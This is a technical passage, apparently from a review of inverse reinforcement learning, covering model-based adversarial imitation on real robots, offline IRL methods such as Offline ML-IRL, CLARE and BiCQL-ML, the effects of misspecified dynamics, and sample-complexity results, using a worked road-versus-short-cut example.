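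In a simulated driving task, MPAIL reached its best performance with less than half as much interaction as GAIL. But its planner already had a standard approximate model of a car, which left out effects such as wheel slip. On cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole, MPAIL had to learn the model as it went and showed no clear advantage over model-free methods. Han and colleagues suspect it needed extra exploration to overcome errors in the model and an uninformative early reward.

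They also trained GAIL in simulation from a single real trajectory, then tested it on a small real car. GAIL's policy strayed from the path by 0.56 m on average over its best five laps. A planner using the reward and value function from the same GAIL run strayed by 0.37 m, and MPAIL by 0.17 m. So a reward learned without a model can be useful for model-based planning, though this one required tuning by hand. The reward may have remained informative because GAIL had not reliably matched the expert in training. If it had matched the expert perfectly, the discriminator's output would have been constant.

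### How MPAIL2 works

The same group's next method learns everything from scratch on a physical robot. In Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, the demonstrations are camera images and joint readings, again without actions. MPAIL2 trains five networks:

- An encoder turns each observation into a latent state z, a list of 512 numbers.
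- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- A reward r(z,z') scores the change from one latent state to the next.
- A value function Q(z,a) estimates the return beyond the planner's horizon.
- A policy proposes seven actions at a time.

The encoder and dynamics model share a prediction loss:

Σ ρᵏ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖², summed over future steps k,

where ẑ is the prediction, z is the encoding of what the camera later saw, and ρ = 0.95 gives slightly less weight to distant steps. The model has to feed its own predictions back in for up to seven steps, so the loss penalizes compounding errors directly. An encoder that mapped every image to the same point would make this loss zero. To discourage that, each update treats the encoded future images as fixed targets.

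The reward network learns to give demonstrated transitions higher scores than those in the replay buffer. A penalty keeps the network's slope close to one, which prevents it from separating the two sets with arbitrarily large rewards. Because the reward depends on pairs of states, the method does not need to guess the demonstrator's actions. Some other methods guess them with an inverse dynamics model, but *Learning from Observation* points out that this model may get some of the actions wrong.

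The value function and policy learn from returns that combine predicted rewards over several steps with the value function's own estimates. To choose a real action, the planner then works as follows:

1. Generate 512 sequences of seven actions. About 5% come from the policy, and the rest are random variations on the previous plan.
2. Run each sequence through the dynamics model, and add up its discounted rewards and the discounted value of where it ends.
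3. Average the best 64 sequences, giving higher-scoring ones more weight, and generate new variations around the average. Do this for five rounds.
4. Execute the first action of a sequence drawn from the final distribution.

Each real action therefore takes about 18,000 predictions. The short horizon limits the growth of model error, and the value function accounts for what happens later.

Han and colleagues keep the reward and value losses from changing the encoder. When they let these losses change it in a simulated pushing task, the latent states of the demonstrations collapsed to nearly a single point for part of training in four of five runs. The reward then could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behavior, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

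### Results on real robots

Han and colleagues tested MPAIL2 on two robot arms. The tasks were pushing a block past a line, picking up a block and placing it past a line, and putting a mug on a plate. People supplied 10 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 15 for the mug. The researchers trained each method three times per task and evaluated it on about 50 trials across the three runs.

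They also tested MPAIL2 without its planner, which then acted through the policy alone, and a model-free version based on DAC. The table shows the percentage of successful trials at the best saved checkpoint, followed by the last checkpoint:

| Task | MPAIL2 | Model without planner | Model-free DAC | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 100, 62 | 64, 34 | 0, 0 | 94 |
| Pick-and-place | 82, 68 | 16, 16 | 0, 0 | 12 |
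| Mug on plate | 55, 35 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 34 |
| Block pushing, one fixed camera | 63, 59 | 29, 26 | 0, 0 | 26 |

Behavior cloning is a strong comparison here because it used a modern method, Diffusion Policy, and was trained on the demonstrators' actions. A reinforcement learning method trained on both actions and rewards never succeeded in these real-robot tests.

MPAIL2 learned pick-and-place in under 40 minutes, including resets and updates. If it took about ten actions a second, as it did on the pushing task, that is fewer than 25,000 steps. The best checkpoint came after about 140 attempts. Behavior cloning often missed the block and continued the motion anyway, whereas MPAIL2 learned to go back and try again.

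The best-checkpoint results make the interactive methods look somewhat better than they are. Han and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten episodes, tested the later ones, and then chose the best. They treated all the interactive methods the same way, but someone deploying a robot would need to know when to stop training without running those tests. Taking the highest of several noisy success rates also tends to overstate the true rate. At the last checkpoint, MPAIL2 did worse than behavior cloning at pushing and about as well with the mug, but its lead in pick-and-place remained large.

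### What the robot comparison isolates

Removing the planner leaves the losses for the encoder, dynamics, reward and value largely unchanged, so the fall from 82% to 16% in pick-and-place is good evidence that planning helped at this small budget, even with only three runs.

The fall from 16% to 0% is harder to interpret because removing the model changes several things at once. The model-free version lacks the prediction loss that trains MPAIL2's encoder, so it learns image features from the value loss alone. It also updates its value estimates using one step at a time instead of several. Better image features could explain part of the difference, even if predicting the consequences of actions contributed little.

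Han and colleagues modified all the IRL baselines. They added an encoder to DAC and report that other attempts to improve it made no noticeable difference. These changes probably made DAC stronger on images than the original, but the test does not show how well a model-free method designed for this setting would do.

The training runs were also short, with a standard length of 150 episodes for block pushing. In a longer simulated test of pushing from images, DAC had no successes a fifth of the way through, when the model without a planner had reached a success rate of 40%. By the end, DAC had reached 59%, compared with 35% for the model without a planner and 73% for MPAIL2. DAC's lack of success on the real robots is therefore evidence that it learns slowly, not that it can't learn such tasks.

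The planner's advantage changed during training as well. In the same simulated task, Han and colleagues ran saved versions of MPAIL2 with the planner and with the policy's average action:

| Training iteration | With planner | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 22% |
| 200 | 70% | 36% |
| 300 | 41% | 34% |
| 400 | 36% | 58% |
| 500 | 34% | 63% |

Early in training, the reward changes quickly, and the planner can adapt to a new reward before the policy does. Later, the reward stabilizes, and the planner's averaged plan diverges from the best sequence it sampled. Han and colleagues suggest switching from the planner to the policy late in training.

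### Keeping the model for a new task

A model of how a robot's actions affect objects should still be useful when the task changes. Han and colleagues tested this by training MPAIL2 on one task, then keeping all its networks while it learned to push or place the block in the opposite direction from new demonstrations:

| New task | Starting point | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
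| Push in the opposite direction | Previous task | 90% | 64% |
| Push in the opposite direction | Scratch | 88% | 80% |
| Place in the opposite direction | Previous task | 94% | 47% |
| Place in the opposite direction | Scratch | 53% | 43% |

Starting from the previous task made learning faster. The best pushing checkpoint came after 60 episodes instead of 140, or about 20 minutes instead of 50. But at the last checkpoint, the robot trained from scratch was better at pushing, and the two performed similarly at placing. Without the planner, starting from the previous task made pushing worse, with a best result of 14% compared with 53% from scratch.

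Here the robot and its physics stayed the same and new demonstrations changed the reward, whereas reward transfer keeps the reward and changes the dynamics. Keeping only the encoder and dynamics model worked about as well as keeping everything, so the benefit does not depend on the old reward being correct.

### Did MPAIL2 find the true reward?

High success rates show that the reward, model and planner work together on the trained task, but not that the reward describes what the demonstrator wanted. MPAIL2 learns its reward by comparing the demonstrations with everything the robot has done so far, so the reward depends on the robot's training history as well as on the task.

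Han and colleagues checked whether the learned reward ranked the robot's episodes correctly. Late in training on simulated pushing, the rank correlation between an episode's learned reward and its true return was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they computed the reward from the state and action instead of two successive states, the correlation was zero but the robot succeeded just as often, so a robot can evidently perform well even when its reward no longer separates good attempts from bad ones.

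On the real robot, episodes that left the block closer to the goal received higher rewards. However, untrained reward networks produced correlations of similar size between reward and the block's final distance from the goal, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position. Some of these correlations were in the wrong direction. Training made the direction consistently right, but the size of the correlation is little evidence of what the network learned.

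The predictions were also less reliable further ahead. In one real pushing run, the error in the predicted reward grew from 7% of the reward's normal variation at one step ahead to 43% at seven steps. Replacing the robot's action with another plausible one raised the one-step error by only about 9%, so the model made limited use of the action. This matters for transfer because predicting behavior in a changed environment requires knowing what different actions would do.

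A stronger test would be to freeze the learned reward, change a property such as the block's weight or friction, and train a new policy on that reward. AIRL's disabled-ant experiment did this in simulation, but Han and colleagues' robot tests did not.

### Optimism and other comparisons

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use model uncertainty to guide exploration. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within β of the highest. It then picks the policy and model with the highest predicted return under the current reward.

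For the traveller's short cut, suppose β = 2. After ten drives, five of them successful, the highest success probability the learner keeps is 0.79, and it plans as if that were the true value. If this leads it to drive the short cut more often, the new data correct the estimate. After 100 drives with 50 successes, the upper limit falls to 0.60. Optimism makes sense here because the learner can test its estimates by collecting more data. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset lack this option, so they are often pessimistic about states that the data cover poorly.

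Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version with 64 demonstrated trajectories and three runs per task. OPT-AIL, one of the comparison methods, is also adversarial but learns values instead of a dynamics model:

| Task | Behavior cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker2d | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
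| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

The model made little difference on Hopper and Walker2d but a very large difference on Humanoid, which has many more joints. GAIL matched its expert on an earlier version of Humanoid after 75 million steps, so the gap probably reflects how fast the methods learn rather than a limit on what model-free methods can achieve.

Han and colleagues tested MPAIL2 on standard simulated tasks, and it did relatively poorly on Hopper. They suspect the cause is the environment's strict rules for ending an episode. When episodes stop at the first sign of failure, the learner collects no data on what would have followed, which its model needs for planning around those situations.

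## Fixed datasets and wrong models of the dynamics

In offline IRL, the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot go back to the environment to fill the gaps in its model. This setting suits fields such as medicine, where trial and error could hurt someone but records of past decisions exist. In the standard setup that Kang describes, every recorded transition comes from the expert's own behavior. The data therefore contain the least information about the actions the expert avoids, even though IRL has to explain why the expert avoids them.

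Suppose the traveller can also take a ferry, which reaches the town on one trip in four. With w = 2.77, a soft-optimal traveller uses the road, the short cut and the ferry in the ratio 8:2:1. The dataset holds 11 trips in that ratio, and the single ferry trip arrived. A learner that counts outcomes will estimate that the ferry always arrives, which makes it as good as the road. But the traveller took the road eight times as often, so if each route can have its own reward, the learner will infer a dislike of the ferry of size ln 8 = 2.08.

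The error in the model has given the recovered reward a false preference for the road. If a new ferry later reached the town every time, the recovered reward would still predict eight road trips for every crossing, while the true reward would predict one. A learner that could interact with the environment would discover the error by trying the ferry a few more times, but an offline learner needs some other protection.

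### Offline maximum-likelihood IRL

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset of expert demonstrations and a second dataset of transitions (s, a, s'). The transitions can come from any source because they are needed only to show how the environment works.

The first stage fits several neural networks to the transitions, each of which predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution. The second stage keeps this model fixed and looks for a reward, using a penalty U(s,a) that is more negative where the model is less certain. The search has two levels:

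- The lower level finds the soft-optimal policy in the learned model, with r + U in place of r.
- The upper level chooses r so that this policy makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

In the ferry example, a penalty of 2.08 on the ferry would be enough to explain the traveller's choices, so the reward would not need to include a dislike of the ferry.

One complication is that the expert acted under the real dynamics while the policy acts in the model. By the same cancellation as in IQ-Learn, the log-likelihood of the expert's actions becomes

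(expert's average total of r + U) − (average V at the start) + (an error term).

The error term depends on the difference between the real and learned next-state probabilities. The method drops it and maximizes the rest, whose gradient is again the expert's feature counts minus the predicted ones if the reward is a weighted sum of features. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Estimate Q for the current policy in the model, and shift the policy toward actions with higher Q.
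2. Take one trajectory from the demonstrations and generate another by running the policy in the model.
3. Raise the reward along the first trajectory and lower it along the second.

The choice of penalty can change the recovered reward. In the experiments, U is minus the largest spread that any of the networks predicts, which Zeng and colleagues took from MOPO, an offline reinforcement learning method. But real randomness also produces spread. If the ditch is coded as 0 and the town as 1, the short cut's outcome has a variance of 0.25 however many drives the dataset contains. With a penalty of 0.25, the log-odds of taking the road become w/2 + 0.25, so the observed 80% implies w = 2.27 instead of 2.77. A penalty that measured disagreement between the networks would shrink as data accumulated.

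A flexible reward can also cancel the penalty, because the two affect the likelihood only through their sum. With a penalty of 5 on the ferry, a learner that can assign any reward to any action would infer a reward of 2.92 for taking the ferry and fit the data just as well. The penalty helps only if something, such as a short list of features or the smoothness of a neural network, keeps the reward from cancelling it.

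### What the guarantee covers

Zeng and colleagues prove that dropping the error term changes the log-likelihood by at most

γC/(1 − γ) × (average model error over the state-action pairs the expert visits),

where C is a constant. The transition data therefore need to cover only the expert's part of the environment. For a finite problem, the number of transitions that guarantees a log-likelihood within ε of the best grows in proportion to the number of pairs the expert visits times the number of states it visits, divided by ε².

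This saves less than it appears to, because the finite-sample result requires enough data on every state-action pair that the expert visits with positive probability. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability, so the data must cover every action in every state the expert can reach. Having little data on the ferry affects the bound on the average error less, since the ferry accounts for only one trip in 11.

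The guarantee also concerns likelihood. If the expert is soft-optimal for a reward the method can represent, a near-best likelihood means that the learned policy is close to the expert's, which is also the aim of behavior cloning. It does not guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one.

### Benchmark results

The experiments used D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs on simulated control tasks. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from everything recorded while training that policy, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies. Each method had 5,000 expert demonstrations. Behavior cloning and ValueDICE, a model-free method that matches the expert's occupancy, used no other data. CLARE is another model-based method.

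| Task and transition data | Offline ML-IRL | Behavior cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
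| Walker2d, medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL had the highest average score in six of the nine settings that Zeng and colleagues tested. The three exceptions were all on Hopper, where it came last with medium data. The HalfCheetah results are the best evidence that coverage matters, because the score rose by almost half when the transition data included expert behavior, with the same number of demonstrations. On Walker2d, the same change raised the score by less than the variation between runs.

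Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned from medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a new policy on the labeled data with MOPO. This policy performed about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the medium-replay data. The reward thus worked with a different dataset, but under the same dynamics.

### CLARE

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds caution into the reward. Each update lowers the reward for state-action pairs the policy visits in the learned model and raises it for those in the expert's data. CLARE also gives each recorded state-action pair, expert or not, an adjustable weight.

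The weights come from a bound on how far the policy's return falls short of the expert's. With returns measured as an average per step and rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall is at most the sum of three terms:

- 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average model error where the policy goes in the model
- twice the distance between the policy's occupancy in the model and the demonstrations
- twice the distance between the demonstrations and the expert's true occupancy.

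Following the expert into a region that the model predicts badly reduces the second term but increases the first. The policy that minimizes the bound avoids an expert pair when the first term's penalty for that pair exceeds the lowest penalty for any pair by more than 2. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so an extra error of about 0.01 in the next-state probabilities is enough to make the policy avoid a pair. The true errors are unknown, so in practice CLARE uses the networks' predicted spread and a threshold that the user tunes.

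The practical version of CLARE takes all the weight from expert pairs above the threshold and spreads it evenly over every pair below the threshold, whether or not the pair came from an expert. Suppose 20% of the expert data is above the threshold, and the well-predicted pairs below it consist of 4,000 expert steps and 996,000 others. Almost all of the weight from that 20% then goes toward imitating non-experts. This fits Zeng and colleagues' explanation that CLARE scored low in their tests because it copies the whole mixture when demonstrations are few and other data is plentiful.

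Yue and colleagues' own tests used 10,000 steps in total, at least half of them from experts. The table shows average returns:

| Task and data | CLARE | Behavior cloning | IQ-Learn | MOMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, half expert and half random | 2,874 | 18 | 257 | −525 |
| Walker2d, all expert | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,445 | 23 |
| Hopper, half expert and half random | 1,892 | 110 | 524 | 1 |
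| Hopper, all expert | 2,605 | 1,436 | 2,854 | 35 |
| HalfCheetah, half expert and half random | 1,114 | −87 | 124 | −11 |
| HalfCheetah, all expert | 4,975 | 242 | 3,751 | 0 |

MOMAX is maximum-entropy IRL with a cautious offline reinforcement learning method as its inner loop. Its failure suggests that a cautious policy is not enough if the reward can still rise where there is no data. The comparison with behavior cloning is less informative, because behavior cloning's drop from 1,666 to 18 on Walker2d suggests that it also copied the random half of the data, which someone who knew which half was random would avoid.

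CLARE scored 4,889 on HalfCheetah in its own paper, with half expert and half medium data, but 841 when Zeng and colleagues tested it with medium data. On Hopper, it scored lower in its own paper (2,135) than in their test (3,015). The two papers used different amounts and proportions of data, so neither set of scores disproves the other, but CLARE is evidently sensitive to the mixture.

Yue and colleagues also trained a new policy in the real environment on CLARE's reward. Training was more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward's penalties for risk. These penalties can also make the reward transfer poorly, because it is low both where the expert disliked something and where the data were sparse. If a change in the dynamics made an unrecorded route the best one, the reward could lead an agent to avoid it.

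### BiCQL-ML

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, does without a dynamics model and without a separate policy. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the reward fixed and fit Q to the recorded transitions with conservative Q-learning. This minimizes the Bellman error plus a multiple of log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a), where a is the recorded action and the sum is over all actions b.
2. Hold Q fixed and fit the reward by regression to Q(s,a) − γV(s').

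The extra term in step 1 lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data. It also equals −log π(a|s), the loss that behavior cloning minimizes, so it pulls the policy toward the behavior of whoever produced the transitions. Step 2 computes a reward consistent with the resulting Q. Park intended to choose the reward by the likelihood of the expert's actions, but that likelihood does not depend on the reward while Q is fixed, so Park uses the regression instead.

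These steps do not select among rewards that differ by potential shaping. Park assumes that the demonstrations determine the reward and that each full round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. The second assumption fails even when two rewards differ only by a constant. Adding 1 to every reward raises every Q by 1/(1 − γ), and the regression then returns a reward that is exactly 1 higher, so the two rewards stay the same distance apart.

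With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML outperformed behavior cloning, DAC and ValueDICE on three of four MuJoCo tasks, while ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE caught up on some tasks. These scores came from training a new policy on the learned reward in the real environment, so they don't measure performance when interaction with the environment is impossible.

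| | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | BiCQL-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Several networks | Several networks | None |
| Where the caution enters | A penalty during planning | Lower rewards away from the data | Lower Q for unrecorded actions |
| Policy behind the main scores | Trained in the model | Trained in the model | Trained in the real environment |

Park did not compare BiCQL-ML with Offline ML-IRL or CLARE, so it is unclear whether removing the dynamics model helps or hurts. GLADIUS and GenPQR also work offline without one, but they use an anchor or another normalization to choose which reward to return.

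### Three versions of the dynamics

All these methods assume that the expert knows how the environment works. In general, three versions of the dynamics matter: the true dynamics that determine what happens, the estimate the learner uses to interpret the expert's choices, and the beliefs on which the expert based those choices.

Start with a traveller who knows that p = 0.5 and a learner who has it wrong. The learner sees the road on 80% of trips and solves w(1 − p) = 1.39 with its own estimate of p. The last column shows what it would then predict if it learned that repairs had raised p to 0.75:

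| Learner's estimate of p | Inferred w | Predicted road share at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.31 | 64% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 2.77 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 3.47 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 13.86 | 97% |

Small errors do little harm when p is near 0.5. But if the learner estimates that the two routes are almost equally reliable, only a very large w can explain why the traveller prefers one of them. Raising the estimate from 0.9 to 0.95 would double w again.

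Now suppose that the learner knows the true p of 0.5, but the traveller wrongly believes it is 0.9. The traveller's real w is 13.86, and the learner infers 2.77. Driving the short cut a thousand more times would not help, because the learner already knows the true p. It needs the traveller's belief about p to interpret the choices, and the true dynamics to plan a good route.

Watching the expert in two environments can also fail to identify the reward if the expert has mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. If the traveller has not heard that repairs raised p from 0.5 to 0.9, they still take the road on 80% of trips. The learner's two equations become 0.5w + k = 1.39 and 0.1w + k = 1.39, which give w = 0 and k = 1.39. The learner therefore infers that the traveller strongly dislikes the short cut and does not care about reaching the town.

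### How much a wrong model can cost

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a maximum causal entropy learner that matches the expert's state visits under different dynamics from the expert's. Compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment, it loses at most

γR_max/(1 − γ)² × d,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest difference in next-state probabilities at any state-action pair, summed over next states. For the short cut, estimating 0.9 instead of 0.5 gives d = 0.8. Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a learned simulator has to be, and they show that the worst case can occur. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 9,900 R_max, while no two policies' returns differ by more than 200 R_max. The guarantee is therefore informative only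 for d below about 0.02.

Under the wrong dynamics, a match may not exist. If the learner's model gives the road an 85% chance of reaching the town and the short cut a 50% chance, no policy in that model arrives on 90% of trips, so the learner keeps raising w without limit. In Viano and colleagues' robust method, the learner plans as if an opponent controlled a fixed share of the transitions. This method performed more stably than the standard one when the dynamics differed.

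These results concern the learner's return. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. A behavioral model is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. In their definition, the main condition for an assumed model to be ε-robust to the real one is that whenever the two models produce the same policy from different rewards, those rewards are within ε of each other. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behavioral model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

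Their measure of distance first removes potential shaping and other changes that do not affect the ranking of policies, then rescales the rewards to the same size. By this measure, w = 13.86 and w = 2.77 are identical, since both rank policies by how often they reach the town. That is reasonable for an agent whose only aim is to arrive, but it is not enough for predicting noisy choices or weighing arrival against something else. If the road charged a toll worth 5 units of reward, the learner with w = 13.86 would pay it to avoid the short cut, because it assigns a value of 6.93 to the higher chance of arriving, when the true value is 1.39.

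*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when only the transition probabilities are wrong, nearly all behavioral models fail if the learned reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They fail because there is a further ambiguity when rewards can depend on the next state. Suppose the learner thinks the probability p of arriving by the short cut is 0.51. A bonus of 98 for arriving that way and a penalty of 102 for ending in the ditch then average to zero, so the learner could add both to its reward without changing how well it fits the observed behavior. At the true p of 0.5 they average to −2, which would make the short cut look much worse than it is. Multiplying both numbers by ten would multiply the error by ten.

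The paper adds that if the assumed and true dynamics are nearly equal, policies will presumably rank similarly under both. An algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards would also be unlikely to produce such large offsetting numbers.

### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

The expert's choices contain information about the dynamics as well as the reward. If the learner somehow knew that w = 2.77, the 80% road share would reveal that p = 0.5 without a single recorded trip down the short cut. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, use this to improve a dynamics model that few transitions support. Their method, SERD, maximizes

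Σ [log π(a|s) + log P(s'|s,a)], summed over the demonstrated steps.

The first term depends on the reward and on the dynamics the expert assumes, so its gradient adjusts both. The second term fits the dynamics to the observed next states.

Herman and colleagues define separate parameters for the true and the believed dynamics but assume in their experiments that the two are equal. They tested their method on a navigation task on a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the agent had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer, more reliable routes. The learner estimated 45 parameters for the dynamics but only two reward weights, one for the brightness of the image and one for the goal.

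SERD predicted new demonstrations better than both relative entropy IRL and maximum causal entropy IRL with dynamics estimated beforehand. It also needed far fewer demonstrations for a good fit, and its dynamics model was more accurate. SERD again did best when Herman and colleagues applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image. That image had a different layout but the same two kinds of terrain, so the experiment tested behavior in unfamiliar places but not under new dynamics.

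This was probably possible because the reward had only two weights. The same weights applied in every state, so any behavior they could not explain had to be attributed to the dynamics. SERD has to solve the soft equations again after each update, and one pass of its gradient calculation takes time quadratic in the number of state-action pairs.

### Odd goals or mistaken beliefs

If the believed dynamics may differ from the true ones, joint estimation adds a new ambiguity. Suppose the traveller chooses the short cut over the road on 80% of trips. A learner that assumes the traveller's beliefs are correct must conclude that w = −2.77, meaning that the traveller wants to end up in the ditch. But a traveller with w = 2.77 would make the same choices if they believed that the short cut always works and the road is closed half the time. No number of recorded choices between these two routes can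 show whether the traveller has an odd goal or mistaken beliefs.

The two explanations call for opposite kinds of help. A helper should send the first traveller down the short cut and tell the second that the road is open.

As Skalse and Abate recount, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest combination of reward and behavioral model is not enough, in general, to recover both from a single dataset. The learner also needs either other data or an assumption about how the expert thinks.

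### Tasks with known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, get the extra data from tasks whose reward the researcher already knows. They estimate a person's internal model of the dynamics from behavior on those tasks, then use that model to interpret behavior on new ones.

In the two-road example, suppose the traveller sometimes works as a courier, for whom arriving is worth a known 2 units. A traveller who believes that p = 0.5 would take the road on 73% of courier trips, and one who believes that p = 0.9 would take it on 55%. If the observed rate is 55%, the learner can infer that the traveller believes p = 0.9, so the 80% rate on private trips implies w = 13.86.

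In larger problems, a person's actions on one known task are often not enough to identify their internal model of the dynamics. For example, actions on a single navigation task are consistent with a model in which every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals and require the same beliefs to explain the person's actions on all of them. They also test a restriction that allows the person to confuse the effects of different actions but not to expect outcomes that no action could produce. Both methods made the estimates more accurate in simulation, although the restriction helped only when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

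The next experiment tested reward learning in a simulated grid world, with a user who had badly wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, but it recovered accurate rewards when it used the internal model learned from the known tasks. A variant of SERD that estimated the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

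Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. The estimated internal model ran more slowly than the real game, and players seemed to underestimate gravity. Reddy and colleagues then built an assistant that replaced each command with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player apparently expected. With this assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

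This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence about players' beliefs about the dynamics. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. People who know how fast the game runs may still play as if it were slower because they cannot react in time. Reddy and colleagues note that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the real dynamics. The study did not test whether the method recovers human players' rewards.

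*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the idea to agents that see only part of the environment. The method trains artificial agents across a range of possible rewards and assumed dynamics, then searches for the combination that best explains the observed behavior. It recovered both the reward and the assumed dynamics of a simulated agent whose parameters the researchers knew. It needs a suitable range of tasks to train on in advance.

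### A prior on the expert's accuracy

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an assumption instead of extra tasks. They estimate the reward and the expert's internal model P̂ by maximizing the average of

log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s'|s,a)

over the demonstrated steps. The number λ expresses how accurate the researcher thinks the expert's beliefs are. When λ is very small, the learner can explain an action either by raising the reward or by making the expert's model more optimistic about where the action leads. A larger λ forces the internal model to fit what really happened.

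Wei and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with 100 demonstrations of an expert walking from one corner to the opposite one. With λ = 0.001, the estimated model allowed impossible diagonal moves toward the goal, and the learner assigned 21% of the target probability (a rescaled form of the reward) to the true goal. With λ = 0.5 it assigned 43%, and raising λ to 10 made little difference. A two-stage method that fitted the dynamics first and then froze them reached 36%.

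A large λ also helps offline because the policy then learns in an internal model that is pessimistic about unfamiliar places, without a separate penalty like the one in Offline ML-IRL. The model must fit the recorded transitions but can change elsewhere. The rest of the objective is the expert's reward in the data minus the value that the learner expects in the model, so training lowers that expected value wherever the data do not prevent it. This would not correct the ferry estimate, because the lucky crossing is itself a recorded transition, and a large λ would keep the model close to predicting that the ferry always arrives.

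On the D4RL tasks, with ten expert trajectories, one of Wei and colleagues' two algorithms had the best score in six of nine settings. Offline ML-IRL was clearly better in only one, HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, where Wei and colleagues suspect that their method was too pessimistic. They took the competing methods' scores from Zeng and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning those methods.

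The prior resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs fit the recorded data. In the two-road example, w can adjust to fit the 80% whatever the traveller believes, so any λ above zero makes the learner choose the p that best fits the recorded outcomes. If half the recorded short-cut trips arrived, the learner infers p = 0.5 and w = 2.77, even for the traveller who believes that p = 0.9 and whose real w is 13.86. The benchmarks could not reveal this kind of error because Wei and colleagues scored the policy's return, not the inferred beliefs. They leave choosing a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

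## What the sample-complexity theorems show

Most benchmark scores measure a policy's return on a handful of tasks, whereas sample-complexity theorems can apply to the recovered reward itself. An upper bound gives an amount of data that is enough for a particular algorithm to succeed on every problem of a given size. A lower bound gives an amount that every algorithm of a given kind needs at least, on the hardest such problem. Success means an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

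### What the theorems count

The count depends on what access the learner has:

- A generator returns a sampled next state for any state and action that the learner names, and often the expert's action there too.
- In online exploration, the learner begins every episode at the start and sees only the states it reaches.
- An offline learner has only a fixed dataset.

A learner with a generator could request 1,000 ferry crossings. An online learner would have to travel to the pier for each one, and an offline learner would have only the one crossing in the traveller's records.

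Most of these theorems concern the whole set of feasible rewards and leave the choice of a single reward for later. They also assume that the expert is strictly optimal and that episodes last H steps without discounting.

### How estimation errors reach the reward

For such an expert, every feasible reward has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s')|s,a] − L(s,a),

where V can be any value function. L(s,a) is the loss from choosing a, which is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the rest. All three functions may change from step to step.

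*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) bounds the error in r by the errors in the estimated dynamics and policy. Suppose the town is worth 1 and the ditch −1, and the learner estimates that the short cut succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The expected value after the short cut becomes 0.2 instead of 0, so the reward for driving it is off by 0.2. In a longer task, the value of the next state can include rewards from all the remaining steps, so the same accuracy in the reward requires more accurate probabilities.

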